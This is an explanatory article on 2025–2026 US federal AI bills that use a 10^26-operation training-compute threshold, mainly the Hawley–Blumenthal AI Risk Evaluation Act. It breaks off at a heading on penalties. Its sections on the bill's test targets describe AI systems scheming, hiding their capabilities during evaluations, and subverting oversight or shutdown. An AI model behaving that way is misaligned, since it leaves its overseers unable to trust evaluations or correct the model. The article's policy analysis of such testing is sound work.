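# Frontier AI bills with training-compute thresholds in the 2025 US Congress

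## What is a training-compute threshold, and why 10^26 operations?

A training-compute threshold is a legal test that subjects an artificial intelligence (AI) model to rules based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. In 2025 a few members of the US Congress proposed bills that set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The main one, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) of Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar developers from releasing a model above the threshold until the Department of Energy has evaluated it. The number entered federal policy through an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the bills would write the same number into statute.

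Thresholds are common in regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study for that state's governor, defines a threshold as a "simple decision rule" in which a regulator compares some quantity with a set value and whoever exceeds it faces more scrutiny. The European Union, for example, places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. For AI models, the quantity has mostly been training compute.

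### Counting operations

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs, repeating this an enormous number of times. Each pass requires multiplications and additions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of such operations over the whole training process. Most of them today are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers that can have a fractional part, but integer operations, on whole numbers, also count.

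This total is easy to confuse with a speed, because chip makers advertise operations per second and the abbreviations for the two quantities look almost alike. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI processor rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^26 would take about 530,000 weeks of A100 time, or roughly a year on 10,000 of the chips. It would take longer in practice, because chips don't run at their full rated speed. A company with more or faster chips would finish sooner with the same operation count.

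Developers can estimate the count before they start. For the kind of model behind today's chatbots, the usual approximation is:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Passing the token through the model takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. N includes only active parameters because many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and the unused parameters add no operations.

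Training a model with 10^12 (one trillion) active parameters on 1.67 × 10^13 (16.7 trillion) tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 = 1.002 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. A model a fifth of that size would need about 83 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The formula ignores some smaller amounts of computation, so a developer close to the threshold would have to count more carefully.

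It can also be unclear which computation counts toward the total. After the main training run ("pre-training"), developers refine a model with smaller rounds of training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent as much compute, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. They also think it impractical to measure a model again each time someone adjusts it. By contrast, a recital in the EU's AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The choice can matter because, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If a bill says only "training",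 people could dispute whether it covers a model near the threshold.

### Why regulators use compute

Regulators would like to measure how dangerous a model is, but nobody can measure that directly, or test what the model can do, before it exists. Companies do know approximately how many operations a large training run will take before they begin, because it costs so much that they plan it in detail. A government can therefore use a compute threshold to impose requirements, such as security against theft of the weights, while training is still under way.

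The argument for using training compute as a proxy for risk relies on a series of correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, regularly enough that researchers call the relationship a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk, both because people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and because more people rely on them. Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds, accept that each of these correlations is imperfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk." A threshold may therefore cover some large models that are harmless and miss some small ones that are dangerous.

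A more practical attraction of a compute threshold is that it mostly exempts developers with small budgets. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in rented computing time, against $7 million for 10^25. The estimate assumes a low rental price and covers only the final training run, without salaries or earlier experiments. Even so, it indicates that a 10^26 threshold in 2024 would have reached well-funded companies and hardly any university laboratories or startups. Companies that rent out computing power can also check how much a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or model design, so a regulator can compare their figures with what a developer reports.

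A fixed threshold soon becomes outdated, though. Heim and Koessler report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years for the chips used in machine learning, so more firms can afford 10^26 operations over time. Better algorithms also get more capability from the same compute. A legislator might want to raise the threshold in response to the first trend, to spare smaller firms, but lower it in response to the second. Training compute becomes an even weaker guide to capability when a model uses more computation to answer questions, by reasoning for longer or trying many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that works this way. The paper still considers training compute a useful pre-screen.

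Heim and Koessler reach a similar conclusion. They would use compute as an initial filter to decide which models a government looks at, and then use evaluations of the models themselves to decide what developers must do next. They add that a crude measure should trigger cheaper and less final requirements, and that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. A duty to report fits this advice easily. S. 2938 fits it less easily, because its threshold triggers an evaluation that a developer must go through before releasing a model.

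### The number in Executive Order 14110

Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models." It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Companies had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it, who held the model weights and how they guarded them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. The reporting section did not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model.

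The order defined a dual-use foundation model mainly by what it could do. The model had to be general in purpose, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A company can hardly know whether a model meets this definition before training it, so the order required the Secretary to set technical conditions for reporting. Until then, reporting applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

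The same provision also set a threshold for speed, which is distinct from the threshold for total operations. Owners of a computing cluster had to report it if its theoretical maximum speed for training AI reached 10^20 operations per second and its machines met certain conditions on location and networking. A cluster running at that speed would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

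The reporting provision gives no reason for choosing 10^26 over, say, 3 × 10^25. It is a round figure, and the order treated it as provisional, to be replaced and then updated regularly. The EU chose 10^25 for its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model above that line poses "systemic risk" and requires its provider to evaluate it and report serious incidents. Heim and Koessler, writing about both laws, stress that the risk at a given level of compute is very uncertain. By July 2025, 10^26 had nonetheless "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny," according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). It seems to have become a standard more because of precedent and the small number of companies it reached than because of evidence that models become dangerous at that point.

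The order also instructed the Department of Energy to develop tools for evaluating whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. The department was therefore already supposed to be building some of the expertise that S. 2938 would depend on.

### Revocation and the competitiveness agenda

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, in an order that revoked many of his predecessor's actions (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This ended the federal reporting duty at 10^26 operations.

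Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It described the policies it targeted as "barriers to American AI innovation" and made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." It told officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, and it told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that hindered the new policy, as far as the law allowed. It also called for an action plan within 180 days.

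In July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, like the space race. The plan treats regulation chiefly as something that slows the country down. "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage," the White House wrote, referring to both state and federal rules. The plan proposed that agencies find and repeal regulations that hinder AI, and that they consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funds, though it also said it did not seek to interfere with "prudent" state laws. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) that the effect on states would depend on how broadly the administration read "AI-related."

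The plan complained that Executive Order 14110 "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime." The order's compute provision had required reports from a handful of rich companies, and the White House objected at least partly to what might follow. Quoting Vice President JD Vance, the plan also warned that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents." A high compute threshold partly addresses this concern because it exempts companies that cannot afford the largest training runs, but it would still cover a newcomer that raised enough money to pay for them.

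The administration's Action Plan still addresses the dangers that had motivated the Biden order. It warns that frontier systems, the most capable of their time, "may pose novel national security risks in the near future," including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It recommends that the government evaluate them "in partnership with frontier AI developers." The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce would lead, working with other agencies that have relevant expertise, and the plan lists the Department of Energy among the agencies that should recruit leading AI researchers. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, lists this section first.

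CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to the House Science Committee (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed and reorganized it in June 2025 and made it industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing. It cannot issue regulations, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. The AI Action Plan's section on evaluating frontier models sets no compute threshold and does not make release depend on an evaluation. The administration and the sponsors of S. 2938 were closer on the need for government testing than the language about red tape suggests, but they differed over whether a developer should be free to decline it.

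The White House kept to the voluntary approach when it returned to the subject in June 2026. Executive Order 14409 asks developers to give the government a 30-day window to examine certain new models before other trusted partners get them. According to the Congressional Research Service, a classified benchmarking process is to identify these models by their cyber capabilities, whereas the Biden order used the number of operations in training.

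### How a bill moves through Congress

An executive order binds federal agencies until a president revokes it, while a statute is much harder to enact but lasts until Congress changes it. A member of Congress introduces a bill by formally submitting its text. The bill then receives a number, with the prefix H.R. in the House and S. in the Senate. Members sometimes publish a discussion draft first to collect comments, which has no formal standing until someone introduces it.

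The chamber then refers the bill to one or more committees responsible for its subject. A committee can hold hearings, amend the bill and vote to send it to the full chamber, but most bills get no committee action. Other members can cosponsor a bill to show support, but this does not oblige a committee to act. To become law, a bill must pass both chambers in identical form. The president must then sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto.

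The current two-year Congress, the 119th, runs from January 3, 2025 to January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. To revive it, a sponsor has to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where it starts over in committee.

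## What would the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act require?

Senators Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Congress, 2025) on September 29, 2025. The bill would require anyone developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and give the department the technical material it asked for. A developer that did not comply could not release the model and would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill is short, with fewer than 200 words in its section on developers' duties, and most of the rest consists of definitions and instructions to the Secretary of Energy. A year later, the senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on it, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol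 Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### Covered models and developers

S. 2938 applies to any "advanced artificial intelligence system," which it defines as one trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This threshold is the only criterion, regardless of a model's abilities, its purpose or the size of the company behind it. Biden's executive order used the same number as a stopgap. The Secretary of Energy could propose another definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

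A "covered" developer is a person (in federal law, normally including a company) that "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The commerce requirement excludes little, since almost any product a company offers nationwide meets it. The definition covers many more people than the company that trained the model. Someone who bought a model above the threshold would be a developer by owning it. So might a startup that downloaded a large model with public weights and reworked it for, say, medical use. Even if the startup used very little compute itself, the original model would already have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill does not define "substantially," so it is unclear how much reworking would count.

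The definition also includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of an advanced system, which suggests that a developer's duties begin before the model exists. But the bill defines the system itself in the past tense, and at the start of a run the model has not yet been trained with 10^26 operations. A developer could argue that its duties begin only when training passes that threshold. The earlier date is probably the better reading, because otherwise the words about initiating a run would add almost nothing.

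Even on that reading, the bill does not automatically require developers to disclose anything when training starts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, lists this among the bill's missed opportunities in its favorable commentary, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). MIRI would have liked developers to disclose information before training begins and before they use a model internally. The Secretary could probably ask a developer for material during a training run, but the developer would not have to volunteer any.

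### Participation, disclosure and the ban on release

A covered developer would have two duties. It would have to participate in the Energy Department's program, and it would have to provide, "on request," the materials and information necessary to carry the program out. The bill lists what the Secretary may ask for:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- the model weights or other adjustable parameters
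- the "interface engine or other implementation," apparently the software through which people use the model
- detailed information about the training, the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) and other aspects of the system

The list is not exhaustive, and it includes nearly everything a competitor would need to copy the model. Whoever has the weights can run the model without repeating the training. Training data for a model of this size amounts to trillions of tokens and may include material the developer licensed from others.

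The words "on request" mean that the department must start the process. Unlike the Biden order, S. 2938 does not require developers to report that they have crossed the threshold or are about to. The Secretary would have to learn this from public statements or from the companies, or interpret "participate," which the bill does not define, to include notification.

Nobody may deploy an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with both of these duties. To deploy means to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" the system outside the developer's custody, and the definition expressly includes open-source release. It therefore covers offering a public chatbot, selling access for other companies' software, giving a preview to a few selected customers and publishing weights. Use by the developer's own staff, however extensive, is not deployment.

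The minimum fine of $1 million a day applies to a breach of the ban or of either duty, so a developer that refused to hand over its weights would owe it even if it never released the model. Some press accounts, such as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, describe penalties only for developers who deploy without having participated. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, was closer to the text in saying that the fine applies for each day that a developer fails to submit the required information.

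### The Energy Department's program

The Secretary would have 90 days after enactment to establish the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would mainly offer "standardized and classified testing and evaluation" of advanced systems, to collect data on how likely each one is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident." Classified testing would restrict the details to people with security clearance. This matters in some fields because, for example, a good test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon contains information about building one.

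The tests would have to use jailbreaking techniques (requests worded so that a model ignores its restrictions) at least as strong as those the department expects in the real world. The bill calls for red teams with expertise "comparable to sophisticated malicious actors" to carry out these attacks. Where feasible, the program would also arrange independent third-party assessments and "blind" evaluations, presumably ones in which the assessors do not know whose model they are examining.

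Each participating developer would get a formal report identifying the safety measures and the risks that the program evaluated. The program would also develop recommended containment protocols, contingency plans and ways to reduce the risks it found. Blumenthal said when he introduced the bill that it would inform the public about AI's benefits and pitfalls. Under the text, however, the reports go to developers and the recommendations to Congress, and the department doesn't have to publish its results.

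The department already does some work of this kind. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes Mjölnir, a platform that one of its offices built with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Users such as utilities and grid operators upload models and attack them to measure how easily someone could manipulate them or make them leak information. S. 2938 would require much more, because the department would have to test the largest models in existence for deception and loss of control, and developers would be required to participate.

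Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight. If the program took the full 90 days to start, this would leave 270 days to test models and draw conclusions. The plan would have to summarize the test results and recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures based on them. It would also have to:

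- outline proposals for automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing
- propose ways to keep rules current as algorithms improve
- suggest changes in resources, such as more funding or a new agency
- evaluate whether the tested systems might escape human oversight, threaten economic competition, undermine civil liberties or pose existential risks

The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year. The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The section on developers' duties has no end date, but in practice the duties would presumably lapse with the program, because developers would have nothing left to participate in.

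### What the tests would look for

The bill defines an adverse AI incident as one that involves any of the following:

- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist organization or other adversary of the US government will weaponize the system
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
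- scheming behavior
- an attempt at any of these

The item on civil liberties, competition and jobs joins the three with "and" rather than "or," so read literally, it covers only incidents that erode all three. A system that put many people out of work would not count unless it also damaged civil liberties and competition. The sponsors probably meant that any one would be enough, since they have described the bill as addressing labor concerns in their own right.

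A loss-of-control scenario is one in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, deviates from rules that its designers or operators set, or changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization. The term also covers systems that operate beyond their intended scope, pursue unintended goals, or subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. The definition ends with a catch-all for a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity."

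Taken literally, most of this list is very broad. For example, a chatbot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English has behaved contrary to its instructions. Only the catch-all mentions harm, although a lawyer could argue that the word "otherwise" implies harm in the earlier items too. The breadth would not expose developers to fines, because a model's misbehavior is not itself a violation and the bill does not require anyone to report incidents. But it could make the test results less useful, because the program is supposed to estimate the likelihood of incidents and every current model sometimes disobeys an instruction. The department would have to adopt a narrower definition before it could use its estimates to distinguish between models.

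The Act defines scheming behavior as behavior by an AI system to deceive its human designers or operators, such as hiding its true capabilities and objectives or attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. Subverting these mechanisms overlaps with loss of control. Hiding capabilities is a particular problem for a testing program, because a model that deliberately performs worse during an evaluation would make the evaluation unreliable. Deceiving an ordinary user does not count unless the user is also an operator.

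The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has three characteristics or that someone could easily modify to have them. It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives. It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. And it may be able to change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control. AI researchers mostly reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but under the bill's second condition, a system that only equals human performance could qualify.

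No duty for developers depends on the definition of superintelligence. The bill covers a model based on its training compute alone, although MeriTalk described the covered systems as including "those that may attain superintelligence." The definition matters for the department's program, which would help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, escape human control or pose existential threats. If superintelligence "seems likely to arise," the program would also develop options for preventing or managing its development, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures."

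Nationalization would mean the government taking ownership of AI companies or their systems. The clause does not give the department power to do this. It requires officials to prepare options, but they do not have to recommend nationalization over any other. It also does not specify who decides when superintelligence seems likely, or on what evidence.

### A model's path from training to release

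Suppose that Congress has enacted S. 2938 and the program is running. A fictional company called Larch plans a model with 1.2 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The approximation C ≈ 6ND gives:

6 × (1.2 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.44 × 10^26 operations

The finished model will be over the threshold, and Larch expects the run to take 100 days.

When Larch takes steps to start the run, it appears to become a covered developer. It doesn't have to notify anyone, but if the department hears about the project and asks for the code, the architecture and details of the training data, Larch should provide them. If it took the narrower view, that the duties begin only once the run has passed 10^26 operations, it could wait until then, which at a steady speed would be the 70th day. If that view were wrong and Larch had withheld the information from the first day until the 70th,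 it would owe at least $69 million.

After training, Larch's engineers use the model to write software within the company. This is not deployment, so the ban does not apply. The department now asks for the weights so that its red team can start work. The bill does not specify whether the department would run the model on its own computers or on Larch's. Because weights are on the list of materials, Larch would have trouble refusing to provide a copy if the Secretary considered it necessary.

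Larch then wants ten business customers to try the model. Because these customers are outside Larch's custody, the preview is a deployment, and Larch must comply with the Act before it begins. For many products, the legal deadline would fall well before the public launch.

S. 2938 gives the department no power to block a model or order changes to it, even if the tests go badly. For example, the red team might get useful help from Larch's model with a cyberattack on the power grid, and the evaluators might find signs that the model concealed some of its abilities. If the department reported both problems and recommended stronger safeguards, but Larch disagreed and released the model unchanged, the bill would not forbid the release as long as Larch had participated in the program and answered every request. The Secretary could describe the findings to Congress in the next annual update.

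It is less clear whether Larch could release its model before the department finishes testing it. The bill sets deadlines for starting the program and for reporting to Congress, but none for finishing a test. Larch could argue that it complies by cooperating fully, so it may release the model while testing continues. The department could answer that a developer has not participated in an evaluation program until the evaluation is over. Under that reading, a staff shortage could delay a release indefinitely, even if no official had decided against it. If Larch released the model 60 days before testing ended and a court agreed with the department, the fine would be at least $60 million.

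The duties would continue after the release. If Larch refused the Secretary's request for more information, it would no longer be in compliance. Continuing to offer the model might violate the ban as well.

### Participation without a pass mark

Several news reports described the bill as stricter than it is. Nextgov reported that a developer could not deploy a model "until it meets the bill's required safety criteria," and referred to models operating without "government clearance." Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) said developers would submit information "for testing and approval before deployment." Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the clauses in detail and mostly accurately, but also referred to "pre-market approvals."

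To deploy a model under S. 2938, a person must comply with the duties to participate in the program and to disclose information. They do not need approval, and the bill contains no safety criteria for models, no official who decides whether a model meets them, and no appeal process. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* is slightly imprecise on this point, because it refers to a developer showing that its "product" complies with the program. The program's stated purpose is to give Congress "the empirical data, lessons, and insights necessary for Federal oversight." Licensing and certification appear only among the things that the Secretary must recommend for a later system, which Congress would have to enact separately.

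The sponsors' own description was more accurate. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, Senator Hawley's office (2025) referred to developers submitting product information before deployment. This simplifies the bill a little, since the information is due when the Secretary asks for it. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* also accurately reported that developers could not deploy until they complied with the program's requirements.

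The bill would also impose more than paperwork on developers. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies it as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. Most of the text does, but companies could still face the daily fine. Patrick Coyle (2025), in *Review*, a post on his blog about chemical-facility security, calls the combination of disclosure and penalties "a de facto regulatory scheme." He accepts that the bill does not authorize the department to regulate developers, but notes that it doesn't prohibit this either. The lack of a prohibition is a weaker argument, because a federal agency generally needs authority from Congress before it can impose binding rules. The department's leverage would probably come from the vagueness of the duties. Officials who disliked a model could keep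 asking for more material, and its developer would be reluctant to release it with a request outstanding.

### The minimum fine

At $1 million a day, a violation lasting a year would cost at least $365 million. OpenAI, one of the largest developers, took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to an unnamed source in the Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, a Bloomberg report. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $40 billion, and the fine would be about 0.9 percent of it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a higher annualized figure of about $50 billion at the end of November, which would bring the fine down to about 0.7 percent.

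As the industry has grown, the minimum fine has quickly shrunk relative to company revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. A year of minimum fines would have equaled about 8 percent of that. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue had reached about $17 billion, the Straits Times reported, and at that pace the same fines would equal about 0.5 percent of annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have calculated revenue differently in the past, so their percentages are not strictly comparable.

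Biometric Update judged that the fine would "bite even the sector's largest companies" and discourage them from treating it as a cost of doing business. At the minimum of $1 million a day, this seems doubtful for a company that takes in $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day. The claim is much more plausible for a smaller developer. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a 10^26 training run would cost $70 million, so a company that could only just afford one would owe the same amount in fines after 70 days.

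The $1 million is a minimum, and the bill sets no maximum. Nor does it specify who would impose the fine or how they should choose the amount. A developer that withheld its weights and released the model anyway would violate both a duty and the ban, and it is unclear whether it would owe one fine or two for each day. Because the fine is the bill's only penalty, these details would largely determine how seriously a rich company took the bill's requirements.

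### Points the text leaves open

The bill sets no effective date for developers' duties. A federal law without one normally takes effect on the day it is enacted, but the department would have up to 90 days to establish the program. Until it did, developers would have a duty to participate in a program that might not exist yet. A court would probably conclude that this duty requires nothing until the program starts. Read very literally, though, the bill would bar everyone from deploying a model above the threshold until then, and a developer that deployed one anyway for 90 days would face at least $90 million in fines. Adding a sentence that delays the duties until the program starts would remove the doubt.

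It is also unclear how the bill would treat models already on the market. The duties to participate and disclose apply to anyone who owns an advanced system, so they seem to cover a company whose model came out years before the law. The ban on deployment is harder to apply. Deploying means taking an action that provides access, and a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers arguably does that every day it keeps the service going, so it might have to comply or switch the chatbot off. A company that published its model's weights before enactment took that action once and cannot recall the copies. The bill neither exempts older models nor gives their developers time to adjust.

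The bill also provides no money, as Coyle notes. Red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers are expensive, and so is the computing power to run very large models. The department would have to pay for both from its existing budget until Congress appropriated more. The plan due within 360 days could include a request for additional funding, but by then the program should have been testing models for months. A lack of money could also hurt developers by delaying the tests, because no release is safe from a legal challenge until the department has finished them.

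S. 2938 sets no security standard for storing the model weights that developers hand over, no limit on who in the government may see them, and no date for returning or destroying them. A collection of the weights of every leading American model would be a very attractive target for foreign intelligence services. The bill doesn't address the risk of a leak from the program, although it lists weaponization by a foreign adversary among the risks the program should test for.

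Coyle adds that nothing in the bill prevents the department from sharing the information on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets members of the public request government records. FOIA exempts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and properly classified records, and another statute makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization. But these laws were not designed for files that would let a thief run a frontier model.

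The ATOMIC Act, a later House bill from Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, addresses at least part of this. It would set up a similar seven-year program at the Energy Department to test advanced AI for nuclear risks. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, the bill includes protections for proprietary business information and trade secrets, and it requires developers to provide "secure access" for the evaluations. It covers only developers that spend $2 billion or more on AI over five years.

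## Which other federal bills used the same threshold?

Federal bills introduced before and after S. 2938 also imposed duties on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In December 2024, five senators proposed a stricter bill that would have let the government block a model's release. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, later copied S. 2938's testing program into a much larger AI package. In 2026, members of the House introduced two bills that use the threshold mainly to decide which companies must publish information or hire auditors.

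### S. 5616 and the power to block a release

Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), on December 19, 2024. It lapsed 15 days later with the 118th Congress, which left no realistic time for a committee to consider it. Some of its wording reappeared in S. 2938. The two bills define "deploy" in nearly the same words, and both cover a developer that is "taking steps to initiate a training run."

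S. 5616 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, led by a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary. Eight agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more.

The bill covered a model only if it met all of these conditions:

- its training took more than 10^26 operations
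- it was either general-purpose and "broadly capable," or designed to produce outputs on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities
- users in the United States could access it

The second condition in S. 5616 would have exempted a very large model built only to forecast the weather, for example, whereas S. 2938 would cover it. S. 5616 would not have covered small specialized models, because even a biology model had to pass 10^26 operations. The bill dropped the lower threshold that Biden's executive order had set for biology models.

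The third condition causes a drafting problem because most of the bill's duties apply before release, when the public cannot yet use the model. Read literally, the definition might not have covered a new model until its developer had released it. A court would probably have read the condition to mean models that the developer intended to offer to American users, since the review process would otherwise have applied to almost no models.

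The bill covered a much narrower range of risks than S. 2938. It let Commerce require developers to test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but expressly prohibited it from requiring tests for anything else. That excluded loss of control, deception by the model and damage to the job market, all of which S. 2938 lists. The office would only have studied "unforeseen challenges and new risks" and reported on them to Congress every two years.

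Even within those fields, the test would have measured how much danger the model added. The Under Secretary had to set a level of "baseline risk," meaning how well a person could create such a threat without access to a covered model. A model that gave toxin-making instructions anyone could already find in a library would add little risk. The baseline excluded only covered models, so it would still account for what a person could do with a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. As those smaller models improved, the baseline would rise and a given frontier model would appear to add less risk.

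#### From evaluation to prohibition

Under S. 5616, Larch, the fictional company with a model trained on 1.44 × 10^26 operations, would run the evaluation itself, using a method designed by the office, and send in the results with a written notice that it wanted to deploy. Larch would have an interest in a good result, but the office could demand additional materials if it decided to look more closely. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department's red teams would attack the model instead.

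After receiving a notice, the Under Secretary "may initiate a review," but could also let the model go ahead without one. A review would compare Larch's results with standardized rubrics to determine whether its safeguards were sufficient. The office would have 90 days from accepting the notice to finish the review, and another five days to report the outcome. The bill did not specify how quickly the office had to accept a notice, so the office could have pushed back the deadline by delaying acceptance.

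If the review found "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security in any of the listed fields, the Under Secretary could prohibit deployment. Several news reports wrongly attributed this power to S. 2938. It came with procedures that S. 2938 doesn't need, because that bill involves no decision a developer could appeal. The Under Secretary would have to explain a prohibition to Larch. Larch could then fix the model and request a new review, which would get priority and also had a 90-day limit, or ask the Secretary of Commerce to overturn the decision, again within 90 days. A developer that lost both reviews and then appealed could have waited up to about nine months for a final answer.

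The bill did not clearly require Larch to wait for the first review before deploying its model. It banned the deployment of a model that the Under Secretary had prohibited, but it contained no general ban on deployment during a review. Larch could arguably have released the model the same day it sent its notice. Commerce had the power to set timelines by regulation and would presumably have used it to close this gap. Without such a rule, the review would have been nearly useless for open models, because nobody can recall published weights.

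During development, developers of covered models would also have had to follow government standards for red-teaming and for reducing the listed risks, starting with how they selected training data. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would have developed or identified cybersecurity standards that developers had to meet to protect model weights. S. 2938 has no equivalent to either requirement.

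#### Chips, cloud computing and data centers

S. 5616 would also have required companies that sell export-controlled chips or rent out cloud computing to check the identity of their foreign customers. They would have had to collect each customer's name, internet address and beneficial owners, record where the customer would use the product, and report transactions that could threaten national security. These "know-your-customer" checks would have applied regardless of whether a customer used 10^26 operations or any other amount of computing. The bill treated anyone in the United States as a US person, so a foreign engineer renting servers from a hotel in Boston would not have counted as a foreign customer.

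Owners of large data centers had to report where they were and who owned them. The test was a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second, the same figure as in the Biden order. A data center exactly at that limit would reach the model threshold in about 11.6 days at full speed, but training runs never achieve the theoretical maximum. At 40 percent of it, the same data center would need:

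10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

Reaching 10^20 operations per second would take about 320,000 of the A100 chips described earlier, or fewer of a newer type. A data center at that limit could train a covered model in about a month. One a quarter as fast, also running at 40 percent, would need about 116 days, but its owner would not have had to report it. The definition could also have included sites that do no AI training, since it mentions fast networking for training as an example of what it covers but doesn't clearly require it.

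#### Penalties

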